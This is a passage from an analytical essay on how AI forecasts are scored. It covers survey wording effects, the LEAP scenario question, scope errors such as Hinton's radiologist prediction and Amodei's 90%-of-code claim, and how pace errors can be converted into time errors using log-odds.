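One possible reason is that the years in the question act as hints. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume the event will happen within that range and give high probabilities only to the later years. Organisers could check this by asking another random group about 5, 10 and 20 years.

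Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area of AI had come since they started working in it. This third approach extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from asking directly about all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. The comparison is loose because each projection covers only one area of AI and doesn't account for any acceleration.

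None of this shows which format is more accurate. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that they don't know, and they give the two equal weight. That is a sensible default, but it makes 2047 a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

### Fitting curves and combining the answers

To turn thousands of answers into one date, the analysts fit each person's three answers with a smooth curve that gives a probability for every year, and then combine the curves. Adamczewski tested how much the choices at each step affect the result.

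The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. Some fits were poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points barely changed the combined forecast, apparently because most fits were acceptable.

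The method of combining the curves matters much more. The original analysis took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. If three people give an event a 5%, 10% and 90% chance by some early date, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. If they give 40%, 95% and 99% by a later date, the mean is 78% and the median is 95%. Adamczewski found that the median starts lower and ends higher than the mean for every milestone he checked. The difference is largest where opinion is most divided, as with the automation of all occupations by 2100, where one large group of respondents is near 0% and another is near 100%.

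Adamczewski also merged the task and occupation answers, with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two versions of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

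Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, where Grace and colleagues published 2116. The merged forecast uses the same people's answers but puts the 50% date 26 years later than the usual headline. It isn't clearly a better estimate. He has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is. He also tried combining probabilities with the geometric mean of the odds, but this didn't work because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%.

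Readers usually see only the earlier of the two original dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the preprint and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. AI Impacts had done something similar in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where it admitted that its headline "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. Anyone who scores "the researchers' forecast" should first say which date they mean.

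### The LEAP scenario question

Errors can also arise when organisers report the answers, as happened with a question in LEAP's first round in 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The panelists then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

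The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these figures as probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that they were predicted shares of votes, not probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

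titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel is fallible and has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" as its most common answer if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

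The scoring rule also affects the answers, because the panelists had to predict what share of the panel would say progress had been rapid. In titotal's example, an expert on a panel of 57 gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 49 panelists to say progress was rapid if it was, and about 11 to say so if it wasn't. (The post gives 13 in one place, but its results follow from 11.) LEAP scored answers by squared error, which makes the expert's best answer the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, about 20 people or 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer is the more likely outcome, 11 people or about 20%. The same 23% belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

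The calculation also works backwards. If an expert expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and a share b when it isn't, an answer of s implies that the expert gives rapid progress a probability of (s − b)/(a − b). The table applies this formula to the published figure of 23%.

| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it isn't | Belief that would produce an answer of 23% |
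|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The reported number equals the experts' belief only if they expected the panel to be unanimous and right. Nobody asked them what they expected of the panel, so the published answers don't show which row applies.

Some panelists also answered a different question from the one asked. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, wrote that he had taken the question to be about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. titotal suspects that others made similar mistakes, because the question was three and a half pages long and had no reminder at the end of what to forecast.

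The institute asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. A direct question about AI progress would then have no agreed outcome, so the organisers could neither score the answers nor reward accuracy. They can instead score predictions of how the panel will vote. Ezra Karger of the institute added that this can help to separate a person's own views from the group's, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict sensibly what other experts will say. Karger also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, so one question had little effect on its conclusions.

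Needing an outcome that can be scored is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't justify reading the answer as a belief about AI. The institute accepted this after talking to titotal and had corrected the report by early December 2025. titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, to learn what they believe, and then adding a question about the panel that the institute could score.

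Bouchard had earlier complained that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress, and that the lack of a slower option may have pulled answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario covers slower worlds too. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them can't have thought it set an implausibly high minimum.

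Bouchard's reply applies to all framing effects. You can't tell from answers to one version of a question whether the wording distorted them, because people can explain away almost any result. The answers about tasks would not have revealed the 69-year gap without the occupation question. Murphy said LEAP was running its own framing tests and would publish more about them.

### How much of a miss the wording can explain

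When a question is asked in two wordings, the gap between the forecasts limits how much of an error the choice of wording can explain. Suppose that machines become able to do every task and every occupation in 2035. The occupation forecast of 2116 would be 81 years too late, and the task forecast of 2047 would be 12 years too late. The choice of wording could then explain up to 69 years of the larger error, but at least 12 years would have to come from something else, such as misjudging the pace of progress or bad luck.

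If it happened in 2060 instead, the same group of researchers would have been 13 years too early in their task forecast and 56 years too late in their occupation forecast. Both errors are smaller than the 69-year gap between the wordings, so we couldn't learn much from either about whether researchers misjudged the pace of AI.

The rule is harder to apply to misses where organisers tried only one wording, such as the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament. The AI Impacts results give a rough idea of what a different wording might have done. At a horizon of 20 years, changing the format raised the chance of machines doing every task from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. The same multiplier would raise the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad only to about 5%. But asking about tasks instead of occupations raised the chance at 20 years from 2% to 30%, which multiplies the odds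 by 21 and would turn 2.3% into 33%. These figures come from different people and questions, so they only show what is possible. A change of format probably couldn't have corrected the Olympiad forecast, but a different description of the achievement might have.

Wording can matter even more when people think an event is very unlikely. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers' answers seem to change less with wording, but they have been tested with smaller changes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, three versions of a question about AI causing extinction had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%, but all three asked for a percentage.

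A wording experiment measures only the difference between the wordings it tests. If two wordings share a flaw that distorts both sets of answers equally, the experiment won't detect it. A small gap between the answers is therefore weaker evidence that the question is sound than a large gap is that it is flawed.

### Which wordings could now be tested

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to its surveys, so anyone could score the two formats separately on milestones whose outcomes are known. The 2016 survey is the best place to start. If it used the same horizons as the later ones, the half of respondents who were asked about fixed years gave a probability that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in 2026. Anyone could score these answers without fitting curves.

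In Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey, as of early 2023, the experts' score got worse when all their dates were made 1.5 times as distant or 1.5 times as close, and the closer dates did slightly worse. In the 2023 survey's question about all tasks, asking for probabilities at fixed years gave a date 1.4 times as distant as the combined date, and asking for years at fixed probabilities gave one 1.4 times as close. If the gap was similar for narrow tasks in 2016, this suggests that each format alone would have done worse than the two together, with fixed years slightly ahead of fixed probabilities. AI has progressed quickly since early 2023, which favours earlier dates, so the ranking of the two formats may have reversed.

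Comparing formats is easier than judging how good the forecasts are overall. Deciding whether a task has become feasible is often hard, but a scorer would use the same verdict for both formats, so a wrong verdict is less likely to favour one of them. The comparison would still cover only 32 tasks.

The 2023 survey has 39 tasks, with about 250 answers each, or about 125 per question format. Several of the tasks look feasible by now, such as downloading and improving an open language model, or finding and patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source project. But the first fixed-years deadline is 2033, so scoring these tasks today would mean reading probabilities for 2026 off the fitted curves. A gamma curve that fits badly misses the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one, and the 10% answer matters most for events that arrive early. A scorer should therefore use curves that pass through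 all three answers, even though the choice of curve barely affected the combined forecast.

We cannot yet tell whether the task wording or the occupation wording gives more accurate forecasts, because neither milestone has arrived. Survey organisers could run a smaller version of the experiment on a single job, such as telephone banking. A random half of respondents would forecast when machines could do every task in the job, and the other half would forecast when the job itself would become automatable. The outcome would be known decades sooner than for all human work, and the experiment would also show whether the gap between the wordings appears even when respondents consider only one occupation.

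## Finding errors about what the question covered

Wording experiments can miss scope errors, because a forecaster may misunderstand two wordings in the same way. Once the outcome is known, a scorer can look for a scope error by listing the reasonable readings of the event and checking the forecast against the outcome under each one. If the forecast was wrong under every reading, a misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. If it was right under one of them, the scorer still needs evidence that the forecaster had that reading in mind.

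A revenue forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, shows why that evidence matters. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would end the year with about $17 billion in combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times 12). The actual figure was about $30.5 billion. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come very close to $17 billion. But she then realised she must have multiplied the organisers' starting value, which was already annualised, by the growth she expected. She would have given the same number if she had read the question correctly, so the misreading didn't cause the error.

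Most other respondents probably read the question correctly. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue, according to Epoch AI. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify.

### Misjudging what the criteria require

The AI Digest's organisers also asked whether OpenAI would report a system as "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk by the end of 2025. The median answer was 30%, and Epoch AI counted the outcome as a yes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a "High" model as one that could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or help someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat.

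Many respondents argued that models would struggle to develop truly novel threats. As far as Epoch AI's analyst knows, they were right, but help to novices was enough to count. How much of the miss this explains depends on how likely respondents thought help to novices was. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model will help experts create new threats, and forgets about novices. If they would have given novice help a 50% chance, and the two are independent, their forecast should have been 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, so it was 45 points too low. If they would have given novice help only a 20% chance, their forecast should have been 28%, so it was 18 points too low.

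The smaller effect is probably closer to the truth, because respondents also doubted that models would give novices meaningful help. So part of the miss was a scope error, and the rest came from underestimating what models could do. Epoch AI cites an earlier study in which superforecasters and biology experts underestimated models in the same way.

The outcome also depends on how the question is read, because OpenAI changed its definitions in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. Helping an expert develop a new threat no longer counts towards "High", although helping develop a highly dangerous one would make a model "Critical". The "High" rating also no longer covers nuclear and radiological threats. In July, OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would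 treat the product as "High" as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product met the threshold.

| Reading of the question | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI treats a system as "High" for biological and chemical risk | Yes, from July |
| OpenAI gives a system the "High" rating that the 2023 framework defined | No, because OpenAI had replaced that framework |
| A model can give novices meaningful help with a biological threat | Not established |
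| A model can help an expert develop a new kind of threat | No, as far as Epoch AI's analyst knew |

The 30% forecast looks clearly too low only in the first row. Epoch AI writes that GPT-5.2, released in December, seems to have met the bar for helping novices. In its safety report on that model, OpenAI still described its models as "on the cusp" of this ability, although it was treating them as "High". The company had used the same phrase early in 2025, when its models were still below "High", as Binksmith and colleagues noted at the time. Much of the change over the year was in how OpenAI handled its uncertainty, which a forecaster who thought only about the models' abilities would have had little reason to expect. On the same question, Metaculus forecasters at one point put the probability at just 10%.

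### Misjudging who will measure and report

A forecast of the best published score predicts both what AI systems can do and what someone will test and publish. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, the AI Digest's median forecast was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. Many respondents expected AI companies to hold back high scores, because those scores would attract scrutiny and suggest that a model could help with real attacks.

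Suppose a respondent thought the best system would score 80%, but gave only a 60% chance that anyone would publish the result, with the record otherwise staying at the 35% the organisers had listed. The respondent's average expectation for the published score would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 35, which is 62%. So someone who was almost exactly right about the technology could have given a forecast 20 points too low. (The numbers are invented, and other beliefs would also lead to 62%.)

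The published score came from Anthropic, which had reimplemented 39 of the 40 tasks. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of those 39, according to Cotra's review. The survey's rules referred to all 40 tasks, so the score would be 80% if the model had failed the missing task and 82.5% if it had solved it. The median forecast is therefore at least 18 percentage points too low as a forecast of the published score. It is also too low as a forecast of ability, because the best systems can do at least as well as a published score.

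Rereading the question therefore doesn't change the verdict, but it suggests two possible causes. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some of them expected secrecy, but they also called the tasks hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend, which is a pace error. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because the organisers asked for one number. They could have asked separately for the score the best model would get if tested and for the probability that someone would publish it.

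Respondents who expected secrecy about hacking scores may also have expected OpenAI to understate its risk ratings. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the forecasting error on biological risk, because the same argument applies to cybersecurity and model autonomy. The median respondent gave better than even odds that OpenAI would raise both of those ratings, and it did.

### Inferring a wide effect from a narrow skill

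In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". In a fuller version, slightly paraphrased in the discussion thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he adds that it might take ten years. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and a poster in the thread puts the ten-year one at November 2026.

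The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that software would do better than radiologists, and he advised hospitals and students to act as though the job would disappear. Many people remember only that the job was supposed to disappear. In 2024 a young doctor wrote in The New Republic that Hinton had predicted the doctor's job would be obsolete by then.

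AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, marks Hinton's as missed. It cites a 17.3% rise in the number of US radiologists, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and a projection that the number will grow another 25.7% by 2055 without ending the current shortage. The count doesn't cover exactly the years Hinton was talking about, but it leaves little doubt that the number of radiologists rose over that period.

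| Reading of Hinton's remark | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI will read some kinds of scan better than radiologists | Headcounts can't settle it; it needs a direct comparison for each kind of scan |
| AI will be able to do a radiologist's whole job | Wrong by 2021, and apparently still wrong in 2026 |
| The number of radiologists will fall | Wrong, since it rose |
| Students should not train as radiologists | Wrong, since there is a shortage |

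According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since told the New York Times that his main mistake was focusing too narrowly on image analysis, and that AI is making radiologists much more efficient and accurate. That makes his mistake a scope error, because radiologists also do work that scan-reading software can't take over, such as guiding a surgical instrument with live images.

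Even for reading scans, better software would not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists hospitals need. If AI let each radiologist read 50% more scans, a workforce 17% larger could read about 76% more in total. Hospitals would need all of those radiologists if faster, cheaper readings led doctors to order that many more scans.

Hinton has also given a different explanation in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, where he says he underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three. That would be a pace error, with a corrected date of around 2031. If he is right, the number of radiologists should start to fall around then. If the main problem was instead the narrow focus on images, AI could read most scans by 2031 while hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

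The AI Digest's respondents made a similar leap from AI's abilities to public opinion. Each month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 fewer than 0.5% named the advance of computers or technology. The median respondent expected that share to reach 2% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the outcome at about 0.6%, averaged over several months, while Cotra cites 1% for December alone. The forecast was about three times the first figure and twice the second.

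A share of 2% would have put technology level with crime and education, which were each at 2% in April 2025. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% thought job losses and worries about AI safety would raise the share. But Gallup asks what people consider most important, and someone who worries about AI may still name the cost of living. Forecasters could in principle have correctly predicted that Americans would worry more about AI and still been wrong about the poll.

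Other polling gives that reading little support. A David Shor poll that Cotra cites found that optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by about 4 points. Cotra calls the Gallup share an awkward measure and would prefer to track AI's typical rank among the issues people care about.

Believing in fast AI progress doesn't seem to have caused the overestimate by itself. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its own staff, including an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, did well on this question compared with other respondents. Epoch AI's analyst also suspects many people picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. Lowering every forecast of AI's wider effects wouldn't help either, since the same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

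### AI writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a much-disputed forecast in answer to a question about jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said the world was not far from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

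Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported that week that AI would be writing 90% of all the code produced, and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast. The context supports Fortune's reading of the 90% figure, since Amodei was discussing programming in general and then said that every industry would face the same change.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the forecast about seven months after Amodei made it and about a month after the later deadline. It charitably takes the forecast to be about Anthropic, and distinguishes code merged into a shared code base from all useful code, including throwaway scripts.

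| Whose code, and what counts | Share written by AI, around October 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Right |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |
| Merged code, across Anthropic | About 50% | Wrong |
| All professional programming | Presumably lower than at Anthropic | Wrong |

The percentages are estimates, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and the post's author had predicted that the forecast would fail. Amodei, who has an interest in the forecast being right, told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he said it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

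Redwood Research also puts a probability on the forecast. If Amodei's best guess was 4.5 months, the middle of his range, he was giving the event perhaps a 65% chance of happening within six months. That probability gets a Brier score of 0.42 if the event did not happen and 0.12 if it did. A coin flip scores 0.25, so the forecast is worse or better than a coin flip depending on how it is interpreted.

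For a single company, the forecast now looks more early than wrong. Redwood Research expected Anthropic to take nine to 15 months to reach the 90% mark. In early 2026, about 11 months after the forecast, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. If Amodei is right about Anthropic, the forecast made a pace error of several months there. It missed its deadline by a wider margin for the whole industry.

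Many people also took the forecast to mean that most programmers would lose their jobs. Amodei complained to Patel about this and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He described much harder steps: AI writes all the lines, then does 90% of a programmer's whole job, including testing and writing memos, then does all of today's tasks, and only later does demand for programmers fall by 90%. Patel similarly said that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all of the software that computers run.

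Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the company's code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Readers who expected mass layoffs made the same kind of error as Hinton. Amodei had said in the original answer that programmers would become more productive as long as some parts of the job needed a person, though he also expected AI to take over those parts eventually.

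### The objection that rereading rescues failed forecasts

People can defend almost any forecast if they can choose how to read it after the deadline. Amodei, for example, picked a narrow reading of his forecast after the deadline and declared it "absolutely true." If a failed forecast has four reasonable readings, each with an independent 30% chance of making it correct, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. Real readings overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

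Finding a scope error helps explain why a forecast missed, but the miss still counts, and the official score should stay as it was under the published criteria. A narrower reading can also weaken the conclusions the forecaster drew. If Hinton meant only that software would read some scans better, his prediction may hold up, but his advice to stop training radiologists no longer follows from it.

The scorer should also accept a reading only if evidence from before the outcome supports it. OpenAI's definition of "High" dates from 2023, the survey's respondents wrote their reasons when they made their forecasts, and Fortune published its reading of Amodei's words in the same week. The idea of counting scripts that someone runs once has no such support and seems to have come up only when people were checking whether the forecast had come true.

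Forecasts scored as right need the same checks as those scored as wrong. The "yes" answer on biological risk becomes doubtful under three of its four readings. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked one as right, an accuracy of 20%. Counting Amodei's forecast as right, because it held on some teams, would raise that to 40%. With so few predictions, a scorer should report the range of results across the reasonable readings.

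### Fixing the readings in advance

The best remedy is to decide what a question covers before anyone knows the outcome. Organisers can list the ways a question could resolve yes and ask for a probability for each. This would have shown directly how many respondents to the question on biological risk overlooked novices. Organisers should also say what happens if a company changes a definition the question relies on. The biological risk question had no such rule, and its verdict went from void to yes. For forecasts like Amodei's, Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic publish an official document stating the share of its code that AI writes and exactly what that figure includes.

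Nobody can do this for old forecasts, but people who don't know the outcome can still choose how to read them. One person gives them the forecast, its context and any reasons the forecaster gave, with the outcome removed. They list the possible readings and judge which one a reader at the time would have found most natural. Someone looks up the outcome only after they have decided. This could work well for an obscure number such as the Gallup share, but it would work badly for Hinton's remark because most people know that hospitals still employ radiologists.

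AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts "blind", which presumably means that they don't see the site's own verdict. But they have probably read about what happened to radiologists in their training data. The site judges Hinton's forecast by whether demand for radiologists or their number fell, and it appears to have set that standard in 2026, when the answer was already known. A model whose training data ends before the outcome would be a better judge of what the words meant at the time.

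The person who decides how to interpret the questions should at least have no stake in the result. Eli Lifland resolved the questions and chose the scoring method for the AI Digest survey, and he also forecast in it. He committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, so he couldn't gain publicly from a high rank, but he still knew his own forecasts when he resolved the questions.

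## Measuring errors about the speed of progress

An error of 20 points on a benchmark is hard to compare with an error of $14 billion in revenue. Converting both into months makes them comparable. The scorer takes the level AI actually reached, finds the forecast date for that level, and counts the months between that date and the date AI reached it.

The conversion is easiest when the outcome matches a number in the forecast. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April, according to Todd. Their date was about eight months too late.

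Measuring Todd's error on FrontierMath requires interpolating between his forecasts. His own medians were 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and AI reached 94% by September 2026. A straight line between the two forecasts reaches 94% in about October 2030, four years too late. A curve that flattens as it nears 100% reaches 94% in about April 2030, three and a half years too late. Todd made these forecasts in August 2025 or soon after, so with either method, he expected AI to take about five years to make a gain that took about 13 months.

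Converting score errors into time errors gets less reliable near the top of a scale. On the flattening curve, a rise from 95% to 97% takes about six months, while on the straight line it takes six weeks. Scorers should therefore say which of the two they used, and be wary of time errors for benchmarks that are nearly solved.

### Baseline, growth, shape and method

A time error shows how far off a forecast was, but not why. Pace errors have four common causes, and each needs a different check.

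| Cause | What went wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale baseline | The starting value was already out of date | Look up the true value on the day of the forecast |
| Growth rate | The forecaster expected too little or too much growth | Compare the forecast growth with the growth from the true baseline |
| Shape of the curve | The forecaster extended the recent trend in the wrong way, such as adding the same number of points each year | Repeat the extrapolation from the same data on another scale |
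| Unforeseen change of method | A new technique changed the rate after the forecast | See whether growth changed when the technique appeared |

The AI Digest's revenue question shows how to separate the first two. The survey gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, so the respondents started from a number that was too low. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

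Let b be the baseline the forecaster used, g the growth factor they expected, B the true baseline and G the actual growth factor. The forecast is F = b × g and the outcome is O = B × G. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(O/F) = ln(B/b) + ln(G/g)

| | Forecast | Actual | Log of actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 0.31 |
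| Growth factor | 3.4 | 4.75 | 0.33 |
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.64 |

The baseline and the growth rate each explain about half of the error. If the respondents had started from $6.4 billion and kept the same growth factor, they would have forecast about $22 billion. Epoch AI's own check gives a slightly lower figure. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion from a $6.4 billion baseline.

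This split assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion to be the value at the end of 2024, but the figure used OpenAI's revenue from August. A respondent who allowed for that was forecasting 16 months of growth, not 12. Going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion in that time means growing by a factor of about 2.5 per year. At that rate, revenue would have reached $6.4 billion by December 2024, its actual value. On this reading, the entire miss came from the growth forecast rather than the baseline.

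The evidence is mixed on which reading is right. Respondents mentioned growth rates of two to three, a range that includes 2.5 but not 3.4. But Cotra apparently reached her $17 billion by multiplying the organisers' figure by the growth she expected. Growth therefore accounts for at least half of the miss and possibly all of it. The respondents' ranges were also too narrow. Only 58% of the 111 valid 80% ranges contained the outcome, a lower share than on any of the five benchmarks.

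Measured in time, the forecast was six to eight months behind, depending on which growth rate the scorer uses to extend it. Separating the baseline error from the growth error matters more for longer forecasts. If the respondents had extended their forecast for three years at a factor of 3.4 a year, and revenue had kept growing by a factor of 4.75 a year, the baseline part of the miss would still be 0.31, but the growth part would be 1.00.

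The two parts can also have opposite signs. LEAP's forecasts of AI-assisted work started from a baseline that was too low and predicted too much growth. The baseline part of the error is 0.72 and the growth part is −0.36, so a correction that raised the panelists' growth rate would have increased the growth error.

### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can equal one from 10% to 20%

Revenue can keep multiplying, but a benchmark score can't pass 100%, so its growth needs a different scale. The usual choice is to treat the score as a probability and use its log-odds. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a task, from 1:49 to 1:24. The table shows what the same step does from other starting points.

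| Starting score | Score after the same step | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 8.5 |
| 24% | 39% | 15 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly the same size as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who adds two points a year expects 14% five years later, while someone who repeats the same step in log-odds expects 60%.

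Log-odds suit benchmarks because, in a simple model of tests, the log-odds of success equal the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. If ability rises by a steady amount each year, so do the log-odds on every task. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks follows this pattern only roughly, because its average score climbs more gradually than the score on any single task.

The AI Digest's benchmark errors look different when converted this way. The table treats each median forecast as a straight line in log-odds, starting from the survey's value at the end of 2024 (for SWE-bench Verified, the 62% that met the survey's rules).

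| Benchmark | Error in points | Error in time |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 20 too low | 11 months too slow |
| OSWorld | 13 too low | 4 to 5 months too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 too high | 4 to 5 months too fast |
| FrontierMath | 1 too low | Less than a month too slow |

The OSWorld error is nearly twice as large as the SWE-bench error when measured in percentage points, but about the same when measured in time. On Cybench, the survey's outdated baseline (35% instead of 45%) accounts for about two-fifths of the forecast error in log-odds.

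The estimated error changes if the highest possible score is below 100%. Epoch AI reports that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench Verified problems are probably flawed, and that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it tested. The median forecast of 88% was slightly above that share. If the highest possible score is 90%, the forecast was about six months too fast.

Time horizons are also an uneven scale for measuring progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes a human expert. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much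 easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A forecast for a system in that flat region could be wrong by a factor of three in task length but only slightly wrong about ability. The overall trend is more reliable. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each system's ability, converted to METR's scale, matched METR's almost exactly (R² = 0.996).

### Expecting the faster trend to fade

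Todd gives two main reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. First, he had not fully appreciated how benchmark scores rise (see the first table in the previous subsection), so he read some of them too linearly. Second, he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or revert to the older trend, and his forecasts often landed halfway between the two. He adds that he gave too little weight to a further speed-up. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

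His FrontierMath forecast can be used to check how much these mistakes explain. The starting score was 19%, and he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, about 16 months later. If his expected speed was halfway between a slow trend and a fast one, the fast trend was at most twice his speed, because the slow one can't be below zero. Doubling his forecast rise in log-odds gives 49%, but the real score was already 94% three months before the end of 2026.

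Extrapolating linearly instead of in log-odds doesn't explain the rest of Todd's miss either, because the two methods nearly agree in the middle of the scale. Extending the 2025 rise in FrontierMath scores for another year gives about 60% in log-odds and 58% with a straight line. In log-odds, progress in the first nine months of 2026 was more than five times as fast as in 2025. Most of Todd's miss therefore came from this acceleration, which he mentions only in passing.

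Expecting the faster trend to fade was reasonable when the evidence for it was thin. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. Its report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate used only six data points. Later releases confirmed the faster trend. METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its old set of tasks, or about tenfold growth a year.

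A forecaster who chose a middle rate between 3.3 and 10 times a year would have expected 5.8, which is too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3.1 after two. Even after the speed-up was clear, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Todd judged that AI had stayed on the faster trend.

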